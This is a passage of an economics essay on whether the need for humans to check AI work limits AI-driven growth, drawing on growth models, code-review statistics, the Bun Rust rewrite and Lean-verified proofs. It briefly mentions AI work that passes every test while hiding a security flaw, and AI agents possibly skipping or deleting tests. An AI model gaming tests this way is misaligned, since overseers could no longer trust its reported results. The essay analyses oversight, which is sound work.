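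| | Verification is affordable | Verification is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Automation is cheap | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Automation is expensive | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

More compute moves tasks from the bottom row to the top row, but not from the right column to the left. Catalini and colleagues call the share of tasks in the safe industrial zone the verifiable share. Only that share of AI labor counts as productive in their model.

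The runaway risk zone is where firms could save money by using AI but cannot afford to check its work. Catalini and colleagues expect many of them to use it anyway, especially when someone else would bear the cost of a failure. One of their examples is a program that passes every test but contains a security flaw nobody has looked for. In the model, unverified work drains the economy's resources, and the drain grows with the amount of unverified AI labor and with how far the AI systems have strayed from what people wanted.

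A shortage of checkers may not slow the economy's measured growth. Catalini and colleagues warn of a "Hollow Economy" in which nominal output explodes while much of it is worthless or harmful. This warning comes from their prose, not their formal model, in which only verified work adds to output. It is still plausible, because a checking requirement limits output only if laws, customers or insurers enforce it, and a firm that skips the review can sell more until something goes wrong.

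### Where new checkers come from

H may also shrink. People learn to check accounts by preparing them, and AI takes over entry-level preparation first. Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop. In the simple version of their model, experience builds up through practical work and training and fades at a constant rate, so in the long run it is proportional to the time people spend practicing. If automation removes three quarters of that practice and nothing replaces it, experience eventually falls by three quarters. If wages stay the same, the cost of verification then quadruples.

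The proposed remedy is simulated practice, in which trainees prepare accounts that no client needs, much as pilots train in flight simulators. The firm used to get useful work from its trainees and would now have to pay for their practice time. That seems affordable if AI labor has made the firm several times as productive, but the firm has little reason to pay for training if its accountants can take their skills to a competitor.

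The argument also requires experts' pay to rise less than in proportion to their experience, since only then does losing junior training raise the cost to verify. But elsewhere in the paper, Catalini and colleagues assume that pay rises more than in proportion to experience. Under that assumption, their formula makes experienced checkers more expensive per task than inexperienced ones, so a loss of experience would lower the cost to verify.

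Experienced checkers' corrections also become training data. When an accountant corrects a draft, for example, an AI system can learn from her correction to avoid the same mistake. Catalini and colleagues call this the codifier's curse, because experts are paid to write down the knowledge that makes them valuable. Refusing would not help the accountant much, since a competitor with similar knowledge could sell it instead.

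It is unclear whether the accountant's corrections tighten the cap on growth. They make drafts cheaper to produce, which adds to the pile waiting for review. But they may also make the drafts more reliable, or teach another AI system to do part of the review, and either would reduce the time she needs for each draft. Catalini and colleagues doubt that another AI system could take on part of the review, because they expect systems with similar designs to share the same blind spots.

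### A cap missing from the equations

Catalini and colleagues claim that the economic value of AI labor is "strictly capped by society's verification bandwidth". Their production model does not support this. It combines human and machine work as

effective labor = (human capacity)^(1−α) × (routine human work + verifiable share × AI labor)^α

Human capacity is the time people spend on steering and checking, multiplied by their experience. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the work that AI can do. Catalini and colleagues chose this form, which has an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, because it is easy to work with. If the verifiable share stays at any fixed level above zero, more AI labor always increases effective labor. Each addition helps less than the one before, but effective labor can grow without limit.

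For human checking to cap growth, the share of AI labor that humans can verify would have to fall at least as fast as AI labor grows. If the share falls more slowly, verified AI labor keeps growing even as the share approaches zero. For example, if AI labor increases a hundredfold while the verifiable share drops from 50 percent to 5 percent, verified AI labor still increases tenfold.

The paper gives two different limits for the share. In the core model, as compute increases without bound, the share approaches the fraction of tasks that people can afford to verify, which is above zero as long as the economy keeps some experienced people. The paper later asserts that the volume of AI work will exceed what humans can oversee and push the share to zero. But the formula for the share counts only kinds of tasks, not the amount of AI labor. If a firm can afford to review one set of accounts, all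 sets count as verifiable in the formula, whether there are ten or ten billion.

The loss of junior training could push the share of AI labor that humans can verify toward zero, but probably not fast enough to cap growth. Suppose all practice stops, experience fades by 5 percent a year, and the verifiable share falls in proportion. If AI labor grows by 30 percent a year, verified AI labor still grows by more than 23 percent a year.

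The equations don't limit how much one person can check, though Catalini and colleagues describe such a limit in words. They point out that someone who can judge the work of one AI agent may be unable to keep up with a hundred at once, and they expect firms to resort to checking samples. Adding the ceiling H/h to their model would formalize this limit. Once checkers were fully occupied, every doubling of AI labor would halve the share of it they could verify, and the claim of a strict cap would hold.

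The claim then depends on the size of h and on whether it keeps falling, and the paper estimates neither. The core model is not calibrated to data, and its diagrams use illustrative values. It shows the direction in which each change pushes the economy. It explains well why checking could become the scarce input, but it cannot show whether the limit is twice today's labor or a thousand times that amount.

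### Judgment as the lasting human contribution

In the work of the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, as Catalini and colleagues summarize it, AI is a tool that people direct, and the lasting human contribution is judgment. One part of judgment is noticing that something could be improved. The other is knowing which action is best in an uncertain situation and recognizing a good result.

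Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb expect the contribution of human judgment to last because someone must tell a machine in advance what counts as a good outcome, while a person can adapt when circumstances change. For example, a company could tell an AI system to prefer cheap suppliers, but a manager might see that one of them is about to go bankrupt. They conclude that better AI tools make flexible human judgment more valuable and full automation less likely.

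Catalini and colleagues object that this advantage shrinks as AI systems learn from records of experts' decisions. A system with data on enough supplier failures may spot the next one before the manager does. On their account, people are left to verify results that can't be reliably measured.

Relying on people to check AI work could limit growth more than relying on them to choose projects. A hundred sets of accounts need a hundred reviews, but one decision to build a railway can direct any number of AI workers. If people only had to choose the projects, each hour of their time could direct more and more AI labor as the projects grew, and the ceiling on output could be very high. But judgment would limit growth much as checking does if every project kept raising new questions that only a person could answer. The argument that judgment remains valuable is therefore a better reason to expect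 high pay for people who have it than to expect slow growth.

### Why growth might reach only 4 to 5 percent

Some economists expect modest growth for a wider set of reasons. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI capabilities are exploding and that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion in output. But they think growth above 10 percent a year is extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years, and that 4 to 5 percent is a much more reasonable baseline for advanced economies.

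They describe this as a baseline rather than a forecast and stress how uncertain it is, but they have bet money that US output per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. The bet commits them to much less than the baseline does, since growth of 12 percent would contradict the baseline and still win the bet.

As part of their case, they recommend asking how much richer people will be in 15 years before guessing a growth rate. Becoming twice as rich requires growth of 4.7 percent a year, and becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6 percent. They expect people who start with this question to predict much lower growth than people who guess the rate directly. The exercise is a useful check on careless forecasts, but it shows only that fast growth would be extraordinary, and people who predict fast growth already believe that.

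Their main argument is that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold together. Two of these mostly concern work that people still do:

- AI has to automate work quickly across the whole economy. Until it does, people perform the remaining tasks and hold back the rest.
- Consumers have to keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates. Moll and Imas mention messy jobs and services that people value for the human contact.

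The second assumption matters because GDP growth weights each product's growth by its share of spending. If the output of automated industries grows by 50 percent a year but they receive only a tenth of spending, while everything else grows by 1 percent, the economy grows by about 6 percent. Rapid automation can reduce overall growth further by lowering the prices of automated goods, so that a growing share of spending goes to whatever people still make. Scarce physical inputs, which Moll and Imas list under the same assumption, have the same effect without involving human labor.

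A third assumption is that AI automates research and development, which makes technology advance explosively. Human work matters to this assumption to the extent that research still needs people.

The other two assumptions would matter even if h were zero and AI did all the work without supervision. One is that people buy the additional output and firms invest enough to produce it. The other is that cyberattacks using AI don't destroy much of the value AI creates. If either assumption fails, growth could be disappointing.

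Checking is not listed separately among the five, and a moderate checking requirement could not explain the 4 to 5 percent baseline. At h = 0.1, output can eventually rise tenfold, which would mean 16.6 percent growth a year if that took 15 years. For checking alone to limit the increase to a doubling, h would have to be about 0.5, so that one person could keep up with only two AI workers. If checking takes much less time than that, the main cause of growth as low as 4 to 5 percent has to be slow adoption, spending on things AI does not make, or the obstacles unrelated to human work.

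## The case that growth can accelerate while people still check

A limit on how much AI work people can check caps output, but it doesn't set how quickly output reaches that cap. Growth could therefore be very fast for years, perhaps indefinitely, while people still approve the results. The limit may be so high that the economy needs a decade or more to reach it, or it may keep rising because checking takes less and less time. Extra compute may also substitute for some of the checking, so that no fixed limit exists.

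The calculations for these three possibilities start from the production function and US figures that Erdil and Besiroglu use, but they do not come from a published model.

### A surge that lasts for years

If h is 0.1, the ceiling on checked AI labor allows output to rise tenfold, which takes about 9 years at 30 percent annual growth. If h is 0.01, output can rise a hundredfold, which takes about 18 years at the same rate.

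These figures assume that capital grows as fast as output, which it cannot do at first. In 2019, the US economy had $3.50 of capital for every dollar of annual output, so increasing capital by 30 percent in one year would have taken 105 percent of that year's output. Output can still grow by 30 percent if AI labor grows faster, by about 42 percent in the first year, but the economy then reaches the ceiling sooner.

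| h | Largest possible rise in labor | Years of 30 percent growth if capital keeps pace | Years if the economy saves a fifth of its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2.6 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 times | 9 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 100 times | 18 | 15 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 times | 26 | 24 |

The last column still somewhat overstates the surge, because it is calculated as if AI labor were free and machines never wore out. Paying $15,000 for each AI worker out of the same savings would shorten the surge by a few months at h = 0.1 and by about a year at h = 0.01. Wear of 5 percent a year would shorten it by a few months in either case. The share of workers who can check AI output matters more. If only a third can, the surge at h = 0.1 lasts four years instead of seven.

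When labor reaches the ceiling, growth drops abruptly. At h = 0.1, output has risen about sixfold after seven years, and growth then falls from 30 percent to about 5 percent while capital catches up.

Slow adoption could also prevent a surge. Spread over 20 years, a tenfold rise in output would average only 12 percent a year.

### Does a surge that ends count as explosive growth?

A temporary surge counts as explosive growth under Erdil and Besiroglu's definition, because a single year above the threshold is enough. They also list a "possibly temporary" surge among their three arguments for explosive growth. But their definition refers to the whole world, so a surge in the United States alone might not qualify.

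Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, define growth explosions more strictly, and a surge that ends after seven years fits neither of their two types. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every moment. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time.

The 30 percent threshold is the better test of how much people's lives would change, since a sixfold rise in output within seven years would be extraordinary whatever came next, but it is a poor test of whether the feedback loop between output and labor has returned. Some of the disagreement about explosive growth is therefore only about how to define it. Someone who thinks checking caps growth and someone who expects explosive growth could both accept the row for h = 0.1, which shows seven years of 30 percent growth followed by a sharp slowdown.

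### A checking requirement that keeps falling

For 30 percent growth to continue with a constant number of people, each hour of checking has to cover 30 percent more AI labor every year. This requires h to fall by about 23 percent a year, halving every 2.6 years. If h falls by only 10 percent a year, checked AI labor grows by about 11 percent, and if h falls by 5 percent, it grows by about 5 percent. A steady percentage decline in h raises the growth rate once. For growth to keep accelerating, h would have to fall by a larger percentage each year.

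A decline of 23 percent a year soon leaves very little time for each piece of work. An accountant who now spends 10 hours reviewing a set of accounts would have 44 minutes after ten years, about 3 minutes after twenty and 14 seconds after thirty. Since nobody can review accounts in 14 seconds, by then she could instead spend the full 10 hours on one set in every 2,600 and approve the rest unread.

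Whether checking a sample is enough depends on what the check is for. If the danger is that an AI system misreads the same kind of invoice everywhere, a modest sample will reveal it, and the sample hardly needs to grow with the number of accounts. In that case, h can fall for as long as AI labor grows. But a sample is not enough if each client needs to know that its own accounts are right, or if a single rare error could be disastrous. Much of the dispute over whether h can keep falling is about how much work is of each kind.

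### Automating a constant share of the remaining tasks

Aghion, Jones and Jones study a similar process, in which the share of tasks people do shrinks, rather than the time they spend on checks. As in the other task models, σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1. Each year, machines take over a constant share θ of the tasks people still do. If θ is 10 percent, people do 90 percent of the original tasks after one year, 81 percent after two and 73 percent after three, and their share approaches zero without ever reaching it.

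Aghion and colleagues show that this produces steady growth, because people crowd into the tasks that remain. With a constant population and no other technical progress, the economy's long-run growth rate is approximately

θ / (1 − σ)

At σ = 0.5, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year gives growth of about 2 percent. Growth of 30 percent would require automating about 12 percent of them each year. A strict checking requirement corresponds to σ = 0, where nothing can make up for a missing check. Growth of 30 percent then requires the human share of the work to fall by 23 percent a year, the same rate as h.

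The result holds only if the economy can build machines fast enough. If automation outpaces investment, capital becomes the scarce input and growth is slower than the formula implies.

Automating every task has a very different effect. Output becomes Y = AK, and growth becomes

g + sA − δ

where g is the rate of technical progress. Because A keeps rising, the growth rate rises too, without limit, which is a Type I explosion. If machines also do all the research, and new ideas make further ideas easier to find, output becomes infinite in finite time. When a constant share of the remaining tasks is all that machines take over each year, neither happens. In one of the simulations in the paper, growth settles at 2 percent a year and labor still earns about two thirds of income, even though machines do almost everything, because the few human tasks are weak links.

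The same holds in research. If ideas are getting harder to find, automating some research tasks once raises the level of output but not its growth rate. Continuous automation raises growth even with a constant number of researchers, because they can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. If ideas get harder to find at the rate Jones reports for the US economy (a β of about 3), 30 percent annual growth in effective research effort improves technology by about 10 percent a year.

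This supports the view that growth can be fast while people are still necessary, but it also explains why growth has not been fast so far. Aghion and colleagues wanted to reconcile a long history of automation with steady growth, and they showed that the two are compatible, so AI taking over human tasks is not by itself a sign of faster growth. For growth to be fast at σ = 0.5, machines would have to take over a share of the remaining tasks each year about twelve times as large as the share that produces 2 percent growth.

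### When compute makes up for missing checks

So far, people have had to perform every remaining check or task themselves. Suppose instead that firms can always replace some checking with more compute, for example by having an AI system prepare the same accounts several times and investigate the differences. A formula with this property is

effective labor = H^(1−t) C^t

Here C is AI labor bought as compute, H is hours of human checking, and t, between 0 and 1, is the weight of compute. Doubling C while H stays fixed multiplies effective labor by 2^t, an increase of about 45 percent if t is 0.54. With no checkers, effective labor is zero, so people remain necessary. But effective labor has no ceiling, because each checker can handle any amount of AI labor, with diminishing returns.

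If labor has a weight of 0.7 in production, human checking has a weight of 0.7(1 − t). Everything else can be bought, so purchased inputs have a combined weight of

b = 1 − 0.7(1 − t)

Growth accelerates if b plus 0.32, the return on research, is above 1. This requires 0.7(1 − t) to be below 0.32, so t must be above about 0.54. An economy could then grow at an ever faster rate even though it always needed people to check its work.

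This threshold assumes that output can buy any amount of research. Aghion and colleagues give a formula that also applies when research needs people. In one of their examples, machines do half the tasks in both production and research, and output still becomes infinite in finite time. But that example assumes ideas get harder to find much more slowly than they have in the US economy. With the estimate of 0.32, purchased inputs need a weight of about 0.76 in both production and research, which raises the threshold for t to about 0.65. Jones has since marked a step in the published proof as wrong and credited Phil Trammell with a correct version, so the result still holds.

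Crossing the threshold may make little difference this century. Even if people do no checking (t = 1), growth takes about 120 years to rise from 3 percent to 30 percent. If t is 0.8, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 11 percent instead of 18, and the same acceleration takes almost 200 years. If t is 0.6, it takes more than 700 years. Growth might be much faster at first if AI labor were cheap, but it would slow before this gradual acceleration took over.

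A more basic weakness is that the formula sets the elasticity of substitution between compute and checking at exactly 1. At any lower elasticity, growth cannot keep accelerating, because checking takes up a growing share of the cost of effective labor as compute expands, and the weight of compute falls toward zero. In the earlier illustration with an elasticity of 0.5, compute starts with a weight of 0.9. Once there are about eight hours of AI labor for every hour of checking, its weight drops below 0.54 and the condition for accelerating growth no longer holds.

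If the elasticity is above 1, people are not necessary. Aghion and colleagues treat values below 1 as the natural case for research, because above 1 ordinary investment would be enough for explosive growth even without automation. The claim that growth can accelerate forever while people remain necessary thus depends on the elasticity being exactly 1, which is a good reason to doubt it. The weaker claim that growth can accelerate for a limited time while people still check is easier to defend. At an elasticity of 0.75, the ceiling of a thousand times the hours of checking leaves room for a surge lasting more than two decades.

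### Fifteen percent growth by 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, describe how the US economy could speed up within a few years while people still do most of its work. Their paper has three scenarios for January 2030:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human tasks done with AI | 4 percent | 12 percent | 30 percent |
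| Productivity on those tasks | 1.35 times | 1.57 times | 2.2 times |
| Share of AI use that needs no worker | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6 percent | +8.3 percent | +32 percent |
| Growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
| Unemployment | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |

The 30 percent of tasks in the extreme scenario are almost half of today's cognitive work (management, professional, sales and office jobs). AI does no physical work in the model.

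Most of this comes directly from the assumptions. Korinek and colleagues choose how many tasks AI can do, how often firms use it for them and how much each use saves. In the extreme scenario, the share of tasks AI can do rises from 14 percent in mid-2026 to 50 percent by 2030, and the share of those tasks that firms use it for rises from 10 percent to 60 percent. Their curves imply that AI's share of all tasks rises from about 17 percent to 30 percent in the last year, which is why growth is so high that year.

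In the extreme scenario, AI raises productivity by only 13 percent. More of the extra output comes from a capital stock 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues assume that investment responds more strongly than past saving would suggest, because investors around the world finance data centers and companies can build them in a year or two. With a much weaker response, GDP in 2030 is 21 percent higher instead of 32 percent. Faster research contributes almost nothing by then, raising the stock of ideas by 0.6 percent, partly because research still depends on physical tasks and partly because new ideas take decades to accumulate.

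The extreme scenario is a level effect that arrives very quickly. If AI eventually did all cognitive work with unlimited productivity, and the elasticity were 0.5 as in the paper, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for a surge would put output at about seven times its old level. Growing at 15 percent a year, the economy would reach that level in about 14 years. Better robots could raise the limit, but the model leaves them out, which is the main reason it stops in 2030. Growth of 15 percent is half the threshold for explosive growth, and the scenario covers only the United States.

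Jones also wrote the paper with Tonetti in which growth reaches just 2.5 percent by 2075, an acceleration they call "remarkably slow". The two papers are consistent because Jones and Tonetti infer the speed of automation from history, while the scenarios use different assumed speeds.

### Who published the scenarios, and what critics say

The scenarios come from the Anthropic Institute. Anthropic develops the AI system Claude and has a commercial interest in people believing that AI will transform the economy. Some of the starting values come from data on how people use Claude. But the scenarios start with productivity gains only about a quarter as large as an earlier study estimated from conversations with Claude, and the extreme scenario includes a level of unemployment that no AI company would want to advertise. The more important limitation is that Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities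 to their scenarios. Peter McCrory, a co-author, told Axios in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that they are "not predetermined". The paper shows what would have to happen for growth to reach 15 percent, but gives no evidence that it will happen.

*What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's public page about the model, says that self-improving AI systems would probably drive the extreme scenario. The model does not explain how that would happen. Korinek and colleagues say that their assumed productivity figures already include any gains from self-improvement.

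In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the economist Diane Coyle criticizes the scenarios, arguing that such studies address how much more AI could produce but not what people would want the extra output for. She also expects AI's share of the economy to shrink as its work becomes cheap. Electricity transformed production, but generating it accounts for only about 2 percent of British GDP.

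Her first point is a valid criticism of the model, which cannot show a slump in which people who lose their jobs buy less and so reduce demand further. Her second is weaker, because with an elasticity of 0.5 spending already shifts toward whatever AI does not make cheaper. A falling share also does not cancel the earlier gain. Electricity is a small part of the economy today, but output is still far higher than it would be without electricity.

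Gizmodo objected that the outcomes the model omits may matter as much as those it includes, and doubted that society would share the gains. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out catastrophic risks. They calculate that compensating cognitive workers in the extreme scenario would take transfers of about 9 percent of GDP.

The assumption about adoption is easier to test. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Korinek says that AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it, however capable it is. Jack Clark of Anthropic expects AI to become very good but to enter the economy more slowly. The median respondent in the paper's survey of 10,980 US adults also expects AI to be able to do most of the survey's cognitive tasks by 2030, but expects people to use it for only 40 percent of what it can do. Those answers imply growth of about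 5 percent, close to the substantial scenario.

### What checking would do to the scenarios

Automated work in the model needs no checking. Each task is either automated, with capital doing all of it, or augmented, with a worker doing it with help from AI. The extreme scenario treats nine tenths of AI use as automated, so h is zero for that work.

Adding a moderate checking requirement would not prevent the surge. In the extreme scenario, AI automates 27 percent of human tasks, and because those tasks become cheaper, the economy buys about 1.8 times as much of each. Doing all that work by hand would take about half of the workforce's hours. At h = 0.1, checking it would take about 5 percent of them. Unemployment in the scenario rises by 8 percentage points, mainly among cognitive workers, so there would be enough people to do the checking if they had the right skills. Paying them would reduce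 the gain by raising the cost of an automated task from about 45 to about 55 percent of what a worker used to charge for it. But at h = 0.5, checking would take a quarter of the workforce's hours, far more than the unemployed could supply.

The paper's formulas can also show what happens if a worker stays involved in every task. AI's direct effect on productivity is nearly the same as before, because it depends on how much each use saves, not on whether a person takes part. Total output rises less because firms need less new capital. If the other values of the extreme scenario stay the same and displaced workers find new jobs at once, growth in the year to 2030 is about 11 percent.

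In that version, each worker is 2.2 times as productive, so an hour's work takes about 27 minutes. If workers spend all of that time checking the AI system's work, h is 0.45. Growth could reach 11 percent without autonomous AI labor or even a low checking requirement, but only if firms used AI this way for almost a third of the country's work within three and a half years.

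## Whether AI work is coming to need less human checking

With a constant number of checkers, the checking requirement h has to fall by about 23 percent a year to sustain 30 percent growth. To find out whether it is falling, researchers would have to measure this ratio for the same kind of work, year after year:

h = hours of skilled checking / hours a skilled person would have needed for the accepted work

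The checking hours include time spent on drafts the checker rejects, because those drafts take her time without adding to output. Quality also has to stay constant. If an accountant cuts her review of each set of accounts from ten hours to five and more errors reach her clients, she is checking less, but the accounts still need as much checking as before.

None of the studies discussed here measures the whole ratio. Most are about software, where companies keep records of who wrote, reviewed and corrected each change. These studies count reviews, delays and defects instead of hours.

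### A company that doubled its pull requests

Software developers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before merging it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labeled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI.

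The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. That left about twice as many for each reviewer. The company coped mainly by changing who did the reviewing:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 percent | 68 percent |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 percent | 21 percent |
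| Approved by a person without comment | about 50 percent | about 50 percent |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19 percent | 84 percent |

If a written comment is a sign of careful review, the share of changes reviewed carefully fell by almost half. Even averaged over all 28 months of data, that is about 23 percent a year, as fast as sustained 30 percent growth would require. Careful review per line fell further, because the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

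But these figures measure only the checking people did, and they may have done less than the work needed. The best evidence that the company could safely drop the missing reviews comes from what happened after changes were merged. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before. After adjusting for how busy each developer was, He and colleagues also found that developers were no more likely to follow their AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature.

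Those signs would reveal a sudden collapse in quality, but He and colleagues warn that such signs miss many defects and any changes that make the code harder to maintain. The researchers tracked follow-up fixes for only 14 days. Bug fixes per developer also grew faster than pull requests as a whole, and the data cannot distinguish fixes to old code from fixes to new AI-written code.

The remaining careful reviews did not get faster. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of carefully reviewed changes took at least 63 hours from the first saved work to merging. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. These hours are mostly waiting, so they are a poor measure of how long reviewers spent reading. But they are consistent with He and colleagues' conclusion that the company kept up by sending fewer changes through careful review.

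Public projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the open repositories of 224 organizations that develop AI. People other than the submitter reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and this rate hardly changed after early 2024. For pull requests with traces of AI, the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower. For contributors who run fleets of AI agents, it fell below 30 percent.

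Some of that difference comes from who uses AI. The 8-point gap disappears when the analysis weights the figures by contributor, and the fleet operators had only about half of their work reviewed in early 2024, before AI agents were in use. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests people write with AI in open-source projects get no explicit review before they are closed. These findings could mean that h is falling or that unchecked work is accumulating, and only a long record of defects could show which.

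### More code, but few more releases

If human checking were limiting software output, AI would increase the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer a year earlier. Together, AI tools raised commits (saved bundles of changes) by 180 percent and releases (packaged versions published for users) by 30 percent.

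The two figures are not fully comparable, because the 180 percent figure includes agents that work on their own and the 30 percent figure does not. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140 percent, still far more than releases did.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which software passes through six stages, from lines of code to releases. Each stage after the first combines the output of the previous one with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, so more code is a poor replacement for the human effort that follows it. With their fitted values, even an unlimited supply of free code would raise releases by only about 9 percent.

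Releases have already risen by more than that, probably because newer tools also help with the later stages, for example by preparing whole pull requests. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the human bottleneck is moving toward the end of the process as AI improves and that the gap between code and releases may narrow.

The elasticity of 0.25 describes all the human effort after coding, and review is only one part of it. Several other things could explain why releases rose so little:

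- Writing code and releasing it are months apart. Demirer and colleagues measured the effect 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, and releases were rising gradually during that time.
- A release can contain any number of improvements, so a count of releases misses growth in what each one contains.
- Developers still have to test and polish a product and find out what users want, which takes time even if nobody reviews the code.
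- AI tools tend to write longer code for the same job. This inflates the number of lines, which rose far more than commits, but it cannot explain the gap between commits and releases.

There may also be too few users for the extra software, which more reviewers would not fix. New apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But each month's new apps together received no more ratings than before, and the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 percent. The study is good evidence that something after coding limits software production, but not of how much of that limit is checking.

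### A million lines in eleven days

The lowest checking requirement in these sources comes from a single project, the rewrite of Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes completing the move in 11 days by supervising about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude running at once. The rewrite added about a million lines of code.

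Sumner estimates that the job would have taken three engineers a year, or about 6,000 hours. Eleven days contain 264 hours, so h would have been only 0.044 even if he had worked every hour of them. At a more plausible 12 hours a day, h would have been about 0.02, which means one person supervising the work of 45 people.

Sumner did not read every line. In each workflow, one copy of Claude wrote code and at least two others looked for faults in it. The reviewers saw only the change itself, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. One reviewer noticed that the program would release memory it was still using, a mistake that Rust's automatic checks had missed. When Sumner saw the same kind of error repeatedly, he changed the instructions instead of the code, so one correction could improve thousands of later changes.

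The main safeguard was Bun's existing test suite, whose roughly 60,000 tests make more than a million comparisons between what the program does and what it should do. Sumner merged the new version only after it passed every test on all six platforms, and he checked that the AI systems had not skipped or deleted any tests.

Eight weeks after the merge, Sumner reported 19 known cases where something that used to work had broken, all since fixed. Many came from lines that look alike in the two languages but behave differently. In one, a check that also updated a list worked in debug builds but disappeared from the release builds that users get. In another, a placeholder number cut the limit on file names from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which was too low for some real projects.

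Later testing found more faults. The team has Claude write fixes, which people then review. By Sumner's count, the new version fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig version.

Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he has an incentive to give a favorable account. Simon Willison, an independent programmer, confirmed part of that account when he examined his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found a version of Bun newer than any full public release (Willison 2026). This suggests that Anthropic trusted the new code enough to ship it to customers, but it does not show how many faults remain.

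Bun's port was easier to check than most work. The old program defined exactly what the new one should do, and the team could reuse tests it had built up over years with almost no extra work. A team building something new has to decide what counts as correct and write the tests as it goes. The port shows that h can be very low when somebody has already done most of the checking, and there is a lot of such work in software. But the port is weak evidence about work like a company's annual accounts, where each year's transactions are new.

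### What longer tasks leave to check

AI systems can complete much longer tasks than they could a few years ago, which seems to suggest that they need less supervision. To measure this change, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how an AI system's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The system's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time.

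The horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is higher. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, published in December 2025, put the model's 50 percent horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes but its 80 percent horizon at only 27 minutes. Newer models have much longer horizons, but METR regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable because its current tasks are too short to measure horizons that long.

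Suppose an AI system does jobs that take a person 5 hours, and an expert needs half an hour to tell whether a result is right. If half the results are right, she reviews two on average for each one she accepts, which takes an hour, so h is 0.2. If 80 percent are right, h is 0.125. If all of them are right but she doesn't know that, she still reviews each one, and h is 0.1. Raising accuracy from 50 to 100 percent therefore only halves h. It falls further only if she reviews faster or knows when she can skip the review.

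Longer tasks lower h only if checking time grows more slowly than task length. If a 5-hour job and a 10-hour job each take half an hour to review, h is half as large for the longer job. If the 10-hour job takes an hour to review, h is the same for both. METR's horizons do not measure review time, so even if they double every few months, that does not show whether h has changed.

### Proofs that a computer can check

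In mathematics, a computer can do most of the checking with near certainty. Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people or AI systems write theorems and proofs in a formal language. Lean breaks each proof into elementary steps. A small core program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

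The validity of a formal proof doesn't depend on who wrote it or how reliable they are. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues present formal proof as a remedy for language models' unreliability and report testing it on open problems.

A person still has to confirm that the formal statement and the definitions it uses match what the mathematician meant. For whole numbers from zero upward, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, because those numbers include no negatives. Someone who forgets this could state a theorem about subtraction other than the one they intended, and Lean would still accept a correct proof of it.

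But nobody has to read the proof. If an expert needs 2 hours to understand a statement and a person would need 100 hours to prove it, h is 0.02. If the proof would take 1,000 hours and the statement is no harder to read, h is 0.002. So h can keep falling as AI systems prove harder theorems.

OpenAI has used this method for its own results. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced solutions that an early version of OpenAI's Astra model found using about $2,000 worth of computing. People then wrote the papers with the model, and the model translated each argument into Lean.

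Experts who read the nearly 250 pages still found problems that Lean doesn't check for, since a Lean proof shows that a theorem is true but not that it is new or important. According to Scientific American, they say that two of the most exciting results use ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, which contradicts OpenAI's claim that there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade.

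In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many have Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that those without them could contain errors. That February, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI had already said that correctness was hard to establish without expert review for an earlier set of research problems. If a specialist needs 20 hours per manuscript, checking 100 manuscripts without Lean proofs would take 2,000 hours, a full year's work, and only a few people may know enough about each subject to do it.

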